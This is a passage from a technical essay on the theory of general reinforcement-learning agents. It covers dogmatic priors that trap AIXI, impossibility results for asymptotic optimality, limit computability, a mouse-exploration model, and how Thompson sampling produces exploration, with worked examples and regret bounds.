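Leike and Hutter's second construction leaves an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps with no reason to prefer one action over another. For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, they alter the reference machine (the universal computer on which AIXI measures program length) so that every program starts with $m$ extra bits. At each step, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one if the corresponding bit is 1.

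All strings of $m$ bits have equal weight, so the environment receives a uniformly random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. With $m = 2$, if the agent chooses 0 and then 1, the environment receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, each with probability 1/4, and the same is true for any other choice. The agent cannot learn the swaps from experience, because each step has its own independent bit. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

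This prior is more contrived than the dogmatic one. The altered machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

For pure prediction, the choice of reference machine matters little. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any sequence by at most a constant, and so does the same to the bound on the number of wrong predictions. AIXI has no similar guarantee, as Leike and Hutter's priors show, because it may never see the evidence that would correct a bad prior.

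The dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$ as closely as one likes. Only finitely many histories have $k$ steps or fewer, and $\pi$ has positive value under $\xi$ after each of them. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all these values, the agent copies $\pi$ for its first $k$ steps in every environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first 44 steps account for 99% of the discount weight, so copying $\pi$ for that long brings the agent's initial value to within 0.01 of $\pi$'s.

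This undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its average value across all computable environments, weighted by the prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi ,$$

where the values are those at the very start, before any history. The score is the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided that the agent and the test use the same prior. If they use different priors, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. One only has to give it a dogmatic prior for a policy that scores that badly.

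The test can also be rigged against AIXI through its prior, the weights it gives to environments. Let $a_1$ be AIXI's first action, and add an environment in which $a_1$ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some prior gives it nearly the highest possible score.

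*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI's guarantee as the basis for the Legg–Hutter score. It carefully states the guarantee as the highest expected reward under the universal prior rather than the highest reward in each environment. It also calls the prior "not an arbitrary choice", since first principles motivate the preference for simple environments. But that preference does not determine which machine to use for measuring simplicity, and Leike and Hutter show that the choice of machine can move an agent from near the top of the scale to near the bottom.

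Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee holds for every prior, but Leike and Hutter show that it also holds for every policy. Any policy $\pi$ and any rival to it must choose different actions after some history. A short program can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, so it does not dominate $\pi$. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action.

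Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, dependent on the reference machine. Of the optimality criteria they review, they consider only weak asymptotic optimality both achievable and nontrivial. Orseau had already proved that AIXI does not meet it.

### Whether such hells are too complex to matter

One can object that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. *Musings on Exploration*, an online post against forcing agents to explore, accepts Leike and Hutter's result but argues that it probably doesn't matter much in practice. Its first reason is that hells incur a complexity penalty, because a program needs extra bits to describe a physical law that takes effect only after one particular action.

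Suppose that the law adds 20 bits to the world's description. The world with the hell then has about a millionth of the prior weight of the same world without it. An agent that compares only these two worlds, and follows a policy worth 0.5, would depart from it for any alternative worth more than about 0.5000005. The dogmatic prior keeps the agent on its policy because it gives hell ten times the weight of everything else when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

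But the size of the penalty depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that any acceptable machine be able to simulate a standard one with a short translation program, and that the standard machine be able to simulate it with a short program too. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translation program in the other direction has to describe $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the standard machine, but it can still be short if $\pi$ is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also presupposes a standard machine, and they know of no satisfactory way to pick one.

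The post's second reason is that most false traps can be exposed by evidence from elsewhere. Small nuclear tests and computer models can show whether firing a whole arsenal would be dangerous. If a giant particle accelerator could destroy the vacuum, experiments at lower energies would presumably reveal the physics responsible. A false trap causes lasting trouble only if the agent cannot find out whether the trap is real without trying the action.

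This is a reasonable point about ordinary fears, but it does not apply to the dogmatic prior, which meets exactly that condition. If $\pi$ does not include the small tests, running them departs from $\pi$, so the agent expects hell to follow. Only the complexity penalty counts against this kind of hell. For an agent that knows very little, the post recommends deferring to a human.

A comment below the post disputes the complexity penalty, arguing that the prior contains simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then switch to manipulative predictions. A short program might, for instance, simulate a universe whose inhabitants deliberately choose the program's predictions. Such a program needs no extra bits to specify the action or the date, since the inhabitants can work these out for themselves. At each critical moment, the agent faces an irreversible decision with no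 earlier evidence to help it. The comment does not estimate how much weight these hypotheses have, so it shows only that the penalty might be small.

According to the same comment, it is unclear what it means for an environment to contain a trap. Suppose that action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and to hell with probability 0.3, while action B leads to each with probability 0.5. If this is a single environment with chance in it, A is the best action, and an agent that takes it has no regret even if it ends up in hell. If the agent instead treats the possible outcomes as separate deterministic environments, it faces a trap that it cannot learn to avoid. The mixture is the same in both cases, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes A in both. In the comment's view, designers should aim for an agent that is optimal by their own considered beliefs, since no agent can be sure of surviving every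 trap. By this standard, a dogmatic agent reasons correctly but from beliefs that its designers do not share.

Designers might, however, want an agent to be somewhat wary of exploring. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately give an agent a prior under which novel actions risk a very large loss, and let mentors explore for it.

### When departing is itself bad news

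AIXI treats its own choices as coming from outside the world it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that are part of that world. Each of such an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe and predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent therefore treats an action as evidence about which universe it is in, and picks the action that, given this evidence, leads it to expect the most reward.

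Meulemans and colleagues prove that dogmatic beliefs can support any deterministic behavior in this setting. For any environment, any number of agents, and any deterministic policy for each agent, the agents can hold beliefs such that every agent's policy is its best response and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs (Proposition 4.29). Meulemans and colleagues call this situation a subjective embedded equilibrium.

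The proof gives each agent a mixture of three universes,

$$\rho = (1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)\,\mu^\pi + \varepsilon\,\lambda_{\text{dogmatic}} + \varepsilon^2\,\lambda_{\text{random}} .$$

Here $\mu^\pi$ is the true universe, in which the agent follows $\pi$. In $\lambda_{\text{dogmatic}}$, actions and observations are random, and all rewards are 0 after the first departure from $\pi$. In $\lambda_{\text{random}}$, everything is random throughout.

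With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent starts out almost 99.9% confident in the truth. The true universe assigns zero probability to a departure from $\pi$, because in that universe the agent always follows $\pi$. When the agent considers what would happen if it departed, it therefore rules out the true universe. The other two universes assign the same probability to everything up to and including the departure, so the odds between them are still 1,000 to 1 in favor of the dogmatic one. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, as it does in the proof, the agent's beliefs about what happens under $\pi$ become exactly true, but it becomes certain that a departure would mean zero reward forever.

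An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a much stronger prior fear to behave this way. Suppose it gave hell a weight of 0.001 and the true environment a weight of 0.999. The true environment would keep its weight whatever the agent did, because an environment does not predict actions, so the agent would depart for almost any improvement. The embedded agent can be nearly certain of the truth and still be trapped, because part of that truth is that it never departs. A version of the proposition also applies to ordinary agents, but their beliefs must predict the zero rewards directly.

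The result shows that such beliefs exist but does not show whether an embedded agent with a simplicity prior would arrive at them. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Bayesian learning does not guarantee a good outcome, even when the agent's hypotheses include the truth. They also say the value of information is often too small to outweigh a belief in catastrophe, and suggest adapting more active methods, such as Thompson sampling, to embedded agents.

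### Mice near an unfamiliar object

A milder form of this fear may help explain how animals explore. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behavior of 26 mice from an earlier experiment (Akiti et al., 2022). Each mouse moved freely in a familiar arena that now contained a new, harmless object. All the mice first approached it cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice and five "intermediate" ones later switched to a confident approach that exposed their tails, but the nine "timid" mice never did.

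In the model, a mouse believes that a predator might detect it near the object, and that the danger rises the longer it stays. Its prior over this hazard has a mean and a spread for each length of visit. Since no predator ever comes, every visit lowers the estimated hazard. A separate bonus, which runs down during visits and recovers between them, draws the mouse towards the object. The mouse also has a degree of risk aversion, which makes it concentrate on the worst outcomes. Shen and Dayan fitted nine parameters to each mouse by simulating the model and looking for settings that reproduced the length, frequency and timing of its visits.

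Timid and brave mice started with similar estimates of the hazard of a short visit, averaging 0.28 and 0.22 respectively. Timid mice differed mainly in expecting more danger on longer visits and in holding their beliefs more rigidly. For example, ten visits without a predator lower a prior estimate of 0.28 to about 0.09 if the prior carries as much weight as 5 observations, but only to about 0.25 if it carries as much weight as 100. In the fitted model, a timid mouse uses up most of its bonus before it overcomes its fear, and afterwards visits only briefly and less often. Shen and Dayan call this "self-censoring".

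Like the dogmatic agent, the timid mice avoid the experience that would correct them fastest. But they still collect some relevant evidence, which the dogmatic agent does not, because a safe short visit also lowers their estimate of how dangerous a long one would be. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach with confidence, although this might take a very long time. The experiment ended too soon to test this prediction.

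A comparison with nine mice that already knew the object gives the hazard prior some support. Eight of them behaved like brave mice, and their fitted priors showed less fear and less uncertainty than those of brave mice new to the object. But their fitted risk aversion was also lower, which is odd if risk aversion is a stable trait.

The oddity is part of a wider problem, which is that the data cannot separate a pessimistic prior from risk aversion. Shen and Dayan could fit the full range of behavior equally well without risk aversion, by varying only the hazard priors. Varying only risk aversion did not work, because a single shared prior could not reproduce the different patterns of visit length. Differences in prior belief are therefore necessary within this model. But Akiti and colleagues had already explained the same mice's behavior with a model that involves no planning, in which learned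 threat values start at different levels.

The model also simplifies the mice's behavior. It reduces each mouse's behavior to averages over a few phases, and it does not allow visits to become shorter, though some mice's visits did. Its bonus for approaching the object is a rule of thumb used in place of a full Bayesian calculation of what the mouse could gain. *eLife*'s editors, assessing the preprint *Risking your Tail* (2024), found the results convincing "given their assumptions". The study shows that a Bayesian agent with a rigid fear of the unknown can behave much like a timid mouse, but it does not show that timid mice reason this way.

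## Convergence results that no agent can achieve

Orseau's theorem and the dogmatic prior both concern agents that maximize expected reward under a prior. An agent that chose its actions by some other rule might still be asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that there are limits here too. Their theorem covers every deterministic policy, that is, every rule that always gives the same action after the same history, whether or not it involves beliefs. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, they proved that:

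- no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, if the discount function is computable;
- no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discount function;
- no policy at all, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal under the discount $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$.

The same limits apply to the wider class that includes stochastic environments, because an agent that succeeds in every environment in that class must also succeed in every deterministic one.

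Lattimore and Hutter argue by contradiction. They suppose that a policy $\pi$ meets the optimality criterion, which limits how much $\pi$ can explore in a simple environment $\mu$. They then build a second environment $\nu$ that differs from $\mu$ only in what follows more exploration than $\pi$ ever does. The policy has the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way in both, which is a mistake in $\nu$. Orseau's proof has the same structure, except that the agent's beliefs limit exploration, rather than the optimality criterion.

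### Why strong optimality fails

The environment $\mu$ has two actions and no observations. "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so the optimal value is 1/2. An agent would play "down" only to check whether anything had changed.

Let $n_t$ be the smallest number of steps, counting from step $t$, that carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is always 3, because the first three steps carry $0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271$ of the weight. Suppose that $\pi$ plays down $n_t$ times in a row, and does so again and again forever. At the start of each run it is about to earn nothing on more than a quarter of the weight and at most 1/2 on the rest, so

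$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \le \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac38 .$$

The gap is then at least 1/8 infinitely often, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. So from some step $T$ onward, $\pi$ never begins such a run.

The second environment, $\nu$, matches $\mu$ before $T$. From $T$ on, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, until the agent chooses down $n_t$ times in a row. The last down of that run and every later down give a reward of 1. A program for $\nu$ needs $T$ and a way to compute the discount function, which is why the theorem requires the discount to be computable. The program does not need to compute $\pi$, so the argument also covers incomputable policies.

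Since $\pi$ never completes a run, it never earns more than 1/2 in $\nu$. An agent that played down forever would earn nothing for $n_t - 1$ steps, which carry at most a quarter of the weight, and 1 at every step after that. For every $t \ge T$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \ge \tfrac34 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac14 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, playing down forever is worth 0.81. The agent settles for 0.5 because it never goes three steps without reward.

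Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but they expect those functions to be pathological. Leike adds that the result also rules out asymptotic optimality in mean for deterministic policies. When the policy and environment are both deterministic, the expected gap equals the actual gap.

The proof does not rule out weak asymptotic optimality. A weakly optimal agent can play three downs in a row infinitely often, say starting at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because such rare runs hardly affect its average gap. Such an agent would find the hidden reward in $\nu$.

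### When a test takes as long as the agent has lived

Under the discount $1/(t(t+1))$, about half of the weight remaining at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$. An agent this patient can therefore have a lot to gain from a reward that it could reach only by playing down at every step from $t$ to $2t$. Testing whether the reward is there takes as many steps as the agent has already taken.

Lattimore and Hutter show that this loses too much reward even when each step of the test loses fairly little. Let up pay 1/2 and down pay 1/4, and suppose that $\pi$ plays down from $t$ to $2t$ for infinitely many values of $t$. At every step in the first half of such a run, the rest of the run still carries at least a quarter of the remaining weight, so the gap is at least $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$. Those steps make up a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so the average gap at step $2t$ is at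 least 1/64. Since this happens for infinitely many $t$, the average gap cannot go to zero.

So a weakly optimal policy must eventually stop making such runs. The second environment then gives reward 1 for down after a completed run. Playing down forever has value about $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac58$, while $\pi$ gets at most 1/2. The gap stays at about 1/8 or more, so $\pi$ is not weakly optimal.

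Weak asymptotic optimality depends on how fast the effective horizon grows compared with the agent's age. Leike cites a generalization from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the ratio of horizon to age does not tend to zero. If the ratio does tend to zero and the horizon never shrinks, BayesExp, an agent from the same thesis, is weakly asymptotically optimal. The table gives the number of steps that carry 99% of the remaining weight under three discounts.

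| Discount | Horizon at step 10,000 | Horizon at step 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic policy be weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | 44 | 44 | yes |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about 940 | about 9,230 | yes |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 990,000 | 99,000,000 | no |

Under the middle discount, the horizon keeps growing but shrinks relative to the agent's age, from about 9% to about 1%. A longer horizon helped in Hutter's result on ergodic Markov decision processes. In the class of all computable environments, however, there is always an environment whose reward is as far away as the agent is willing to look, so a longer horizon also means longer tests.

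Removing discounting does not solve the problem. One alternative to discounting is to maximize the plain sum of rewards, considering only environments where that sum never exceeds 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold in this setting, but their positive result does not.

### Why occasional random actions are not enough

A common way to make an agent explore is to have it take a random action with some small probability, and otherwise the action that looks best. If that probability stays fixed, the agent loses a fixed share of its reward forever. The usual remedy is to shrink the probability over time, for instance as $1/t$. Cohen and colleagues point out that schedules like this work only in much more restricted classes of environments.

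Their objection is that the agent can miss a pattern that is visible only at exponentially rare times. Suppose that up pays 1/2 and down pays 0, except that playing down at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or any later power of two opens a door, after which every action pays 1. An agent that plays down with probability $1/t$ tries the door at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. The probability that it never tries it is

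$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac78 \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \dots \approx 0.29 .$$

In that case, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent has a gap of about 0.4 at every step that is a power of two, so it fails both the strong criterion and the in-mean criterion. It still meets the weak criterion, because at most steps the next chance to open the door is too far off to matter.

Letting the probability shrink more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because the opportunities to open the door can also become rarer. An agent that plays down with probability $1/\log_2 t$ will, with probability 1, eventually open this door. But if the door can be opened only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536, ..., each the square of the one before, the agent's chances of opening it at those steps are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it again has a 29% chance of never opening it.

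Isolated random actions are also too short to discover some rewards. Suppose that two downs in a row make every later down pay 1. An agent that plays down with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$ plays it at both $t$ and $t+1$ with probability $1/(t(t+1))$. From step 2 on, these probabilities sum to 1/2, so the agent has at least an even chance of never discovering the reward. If it never does, it earns about half of what it could at every step, which violates even the weak criterion. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that agents must explore in bursts, and the weakly optimal agent they construct for geometric discounting explores in bursts of increasing length. Leike states more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

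Another method, upper confidence bounds, gives a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried. Cohen and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to environments that may have no finite set of states. In such environments, an agent cannot rely on counting how often it has tried an action in its current situation, because that situation may never have occurred before.

### An environment that contains a copy of the agent

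The result about computable policies can be proved without analyzing exploration. If a program can compute $\pi$, an environment can run the same program. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 otherwise. Then $\pi$ receives 0 at every step, while a policy that always chooses a different action from $\pi$ receives 1.

Lattimore and Hutter do not think this should worry designers much, because there is a single bad environment, about as complex as the policy itself, and the world does not generally seem set up to defeat a particular agent. They make an exception for environments that contain another learning agent, where each agent might need to keep becoming more complex than the other.

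A designer can also settle for a smaller class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter's burst-exploring agent can run on a computer with a source of random numbers if some program can list every environment in the class. This is possible for finite-state Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. No program can list all the computable environments and nothing else, because no program can tell in general which programs will always produce an answer.

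### What randomness changes

Leike stresses that the two results about exploration hold only for deterministic policies. Both proofs rely on a step $T$ after which the agent makes no more long tests, and a randomized agent may have no such step.

For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent plays down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, deciding afresh each time. This probability goes to zero, and so does the agent's gap in the first environment, where down gives reward 0. But the probability of three downs in a row is about $1/t$, and these probabilities have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many of the runs that a deterministic agent had to give up. The agent has to decide afresh at each step because if it committed to all three downs in advance, its value would drop below 3/8 at the start of every run.

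This agent would still miss a door that opened rarely enough, so it is not optimal in the whole class. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, Inq, whose more sophisticated randomization makes it strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, as long as its horizon is bounded.

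Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, and thought it unlikely. A small change to the copying environment shows that no policy is weakly optimal if a program can compute its action probabilities from the history. With two actions, the environment estimates those probabilities to within 0.01 and gives a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The policy takes that action with probability at most 0.51, so its value never exceeds 0.51. The best policy always takes that action and receives 1, so the gap is always at least 0.49. Randomizing doesn't prevent this because the environment only has to estimate which action is less likely, even if it can't predict which one the agent will take. Any randomized agent that succeeds in the whole class, including Inq, must therefore have action probabilities that no program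 can compute.

### Agents that a computer can only approach

Some incomputable functions are easier to approximate than others. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. We can stop the program at any point and use its latest guess, but in general we can't tell how close that guess is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call this approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision" in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

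Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate an agent that is not. They find two reasons why AIXI does not meet this standard.

A program may never settle on one action if two actions have exactly the same value. Suppose its successive estimates of the difference between them are $+1/2, -1/3, +1/4, -1/5$ and so on, approaching the true difference of zero. If the program always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will switch back and forth forever. If it instead switches only when the other action leads by more than some fixed margin, it will eventually stop switching, but it may settle on a slightly suboptimal action.

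The other reason is that AIXI's class includes environments that may stop responding, as a program does when it gets stuck. Hutter's original definition of value counts rewards only in futures that never end, and no finite computation can confirm that a future never ends. Leike and Hutter prove that under this definition, even a near-optimal version of AIXI is not limit computable for some choices of reference machine. They propose counting all rewards the agent receives, even if the environment later stops responding. With this change, near-optimal AIXI is limit computable. Exact AIXI is still incomputable, but they show that it is at most one level harder: a program could approach it in the limit if it also had a way to determine whether any given program halts. In late 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still described AIXI as not limit computable and its near-optimal version as limit computable.

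AIXI does not explore enough, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that an agent that does can be limit computable. They modify BayesExp, which alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. The original BayesExp follows exactly optimal policies for both, and Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable. Their version uses near-optimal policies whose errors shrink over time. At step $t$, the reward-seeking policy is within $2^{-t}$ of the best value, and the agent explores whenever it could gain more than $\varepsilon_t$ of information.

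This agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance in them, if $\varepsilon_t$ goes to zero slowly enough that

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t} \to 0 ,$$

where $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the effective horizon at step $t$ with $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the horizon at step 1,000,000 is 66 steps and the ratio is 0.066. Under the discount $1/(t(t+1))$ the horizon is about $t/\varepsilon_t$, so the ratio grows without bound instead, as the impossibility result would lead one to expect.

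Wyeth and colleagues have since shown that agents based on Thompson sampling can also be limit computable. Such an agent draws an environment at random and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. The result holds even when the environment contains other agents of the same kind.

A limit-computable agent can escape the copying environment because the environment must give a reward at each step and cannot compute whether its current approximation of the agent's action is final. A machine that has to act faces the same difficulty. If it stops the approximation after a fixed amount of computing at each step and acts on the latest result, its policy is computable, so some computable environment gives zero reward at every step for the action the machine takes.

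## How Thompson sampling produces exploration

An agent that chooses its actions partly at random can succeed where deterministic agents fail, but it needs a way to decide what to try and how often. Thompson sampling bases both decisions on the agent's beliefs. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, updates its beliefs on the result, and draws again.

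In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) wanted to use small samples of subjects under different treatments to plan further research. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academic researchers then largely ignored the method for decades, although several people rediscovered it independently. Interest surged after two articles in 2010 and 2011 showed how well it performed in practice.

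### Two arms over six rounds

Suppose each of two arms pays 1 at its own unknown rate and 0 otherwise, and the agent initially considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses on an arm, the agent's belief about that arm's rate is the Beta distribution with parameters $w+1$ and $l+1$. This distribution has mean $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$ and narrows as the agent pulls the arm more often. In each round, the agent draws one rate for each arm from these distributions and pulls the arm with the higher draw. The table shows how six rounds might go.

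| Round | A: wins–losses (mean) | B: wins–losses (mean) | Probability of pulling B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 (0.50) | 0–0 (0.50) | 0.50 | pulls A, wins |
| 2 | 1–0 (0.67) | 0–0 (0.50) | 0.33 | pulls A, wins |
| 3 | 2–0 (0.75) | 0–0 (0.50) | 0.25 | pulls B, loses |
| 4 | 2–0 (0.75) | 0–1 (0.33) | 0.10 | pulls A, loses |
| 5 | 2–1 (0.60) | 0–1 (0.33) | 0.20 | pulls B, wins |
| 6 | 2–1 (0.60) | 1–1 (0.50) | 0.37 | pulls A, wins |

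In round 3, the agent might draw 0.58 for A and 0.81 for B, and so pull B even though A has the higher mean. The probability of pulling an arm always equals the agent's current probability that the arm is best. The loss in round 4 doubles the probability of pulling B, although the agent has learned nothing new about B.

A greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the higher mean, would pull A in rounds 2 to 6 and might never try B. If A's true rate is 0.6, the agent's estimate for A settles near 0.6 while its estimate for B stays at 0.5, so even if B's rate is 0.8, it never finds out. A Thompson sampler's beliefs about an untried arm don't change either, so its probability of trying that arm doesn't fade. Here that probability stays near 0.4, and the probability of leaving B untried for another 20 rounds is about 1 in 27,000.

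The agent also avoids wasting pulls on arms that are almost certainly bad. Russo and colleagues consider an agent with three arms. It has tried the first two 1,000 times each, winning 600 and 400 times, and the third five times, winning twice. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, respectively. An agent that explores by occasionally picking an arm uniformly at random would try the second arm as often as the third, even though more pulls of the second are almost certainly useless.

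### Exploration without a price on information

A Thompson sampler draws a hypothesis from its posterior and plans as if that hypothesis were certain, so it never calculates what it would learn from an action. It explores only because different draws lead to different actions. *Ballad* (2026), which uses the method to choose among language models, describes it as replacing the "explicit exploration bonus" of upper-confidence-bound methods with posterior sampling.

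In the earlier choice between a known arm that gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown arm with a 5% chance of always giving a reward of 1, the Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ never tries the unknown arm. A Thompson sampler that redraws at every step tries it with probability 0.05 at each step until its first try, whatever the discount factor. The probability that it has not tried the arm after 100 steps is about 0.006. By the agent's own beliefs, its policy has an expected value of about 0.492, slightly less than the 0.5 from never trying the arm, but it eventually finds the better arm if there is one.

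Thompson sampling also makes a dogmatic prior less effective at keeping the agent on the prescribed policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent samples the hypothesis that departing from the policy leads to hell about ten times in eleven. Otherwise, it samples a hypothesis without hell and departs if that is optimal under the sampled hypothesis, which lands it in hell if hell is real.

### Why the agent must keep its sample

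A single pull is a complete experiment in a bandit, but in other environments an experiment may take many steps, and the agent has to follow one plan long enough to finish it. In 2000, Malcolm Strens proposed a version of Thompson sampling for Markov decision processes that does this, now known as posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. The agent draws a complete decision process from its posterior, computes the optimal policy for it, follows that policy for a whole episode, and only then updates its beliefs and draws again.

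Russo and colleagues show the advantage of sampling from the posterior once per episode, rather than at every step, using a chain of states with a reward at only one end. Suppose the agent starts each episode in the middle, ten steps from either end, and each episode lasts ten steps. It considers the two ends equally likely to have the reward. If it samples once per episode, it walks straight to one end and learns in the first episode which end has the reward. If it resamples at every step, it moves left or right at random and reaches an end only if all ten samples agree. This has probability $2/1024$, so the agent needs 512 episodes on average. Adding one step to the distance to each end, and to the episode length, doubles this number.

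Some environments have no episodes, so the agent needs another rule for when to draw a new sample. Strens suggested keeping each sample for roughly as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's Bayesian control rule of 2010 instead draws a new sample at every step. They proved that the rule's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but Leike and colleagues point out that the proof requires a finite class of environments and strong technical assumptions, including one similar to ergodicity. Leike and colleagues follow Strens and keep each sample for one effective horizon, which lets them prove convergence in mean for general environments.

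Keeping a sample can also waste time. If the horizon is 44 steps, as in the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the first observation refutes the sampled hypothesis, the agent may still spend the remaining 43 steps on a plan based on that hypothesis.

### Regret bounds

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that Thompson sampling's expected regret on a bandit with $k$ arms is at most of order $\sqrt{km\ln m}$ after $m$ steps. This bound exceeds the lower bound of order $\sqrt{km}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln m}$, which is only about 3.7 after a million steps. In 2021 Tianyuan Jin and colleagues removed this factor with a variant of the algorithm that caps the values the agent draws.

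For a finite Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $L$ steps, Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2013 that expected regret is of order $LS\sqrt{Am}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Osband and Van Roy improved this to $L\sqrt{SAm}$ in 2017, which is ten times lower with 100 states. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAm}$ for any algorithm, where the diameter $D$ is the number of steps needed to travel between the two states furthest apart.

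The bounds for decision processes assume that each episode starts afresh, so a mistake can do damage for at most $L$ steps. General environments do not reset in this way. The bounds also average regret over environments drawn from the agent's own prior, so they do not directly guarantee low regret if that prior is wrong, and the designer cannot check whether it is.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much a wrong prior can change a Thompson sampler's expected total reward. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent's prior and the correct prior give to the same event. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change over $m$ steps is at most $2m^2d$. With $d = 0.001$, that is at most 0.2 over 10 steps and at most 20 over 100 steps.

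This stability does not make Thompson sampling safer than Bayes-optimal planning. Replacing one prior with the other changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most $md$. A Bayes-optimal agent with the wrong prior therefore loses at most $2md$, or 0.2 over 100 steps in the same example. Neither bound is useful for a dogmatic prior, because such a prior is far from any prior a designer would consider correct.

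### When the search costs more than the prize

Thompson sampling doesn't depend on how long the agent has left to use what it learns, or on how little it might gain. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a family of $n$ bandits, each with $n+1$ arms. The first arm gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ in every bandit. A different one of the other $n$ arms gives 1 in each bandit and the rest give 0, and the agent doesn't know which arm gives 1.

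With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a horizon of 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm, earns 99, and has a regret of 1. Searching is not worthwhile because a try succeeds with probability 0.01, a success gains at most 1 over the whole horizon, and a failure loses 0.99.

A Thompson sampler never pulls the first arm, because under every hypothesis some other arm gives a slightly higher reward. It tries the other arms one by one and gets no reward until it finds the good one, after 49.5 failures on average. Its regret is therefore about 50.

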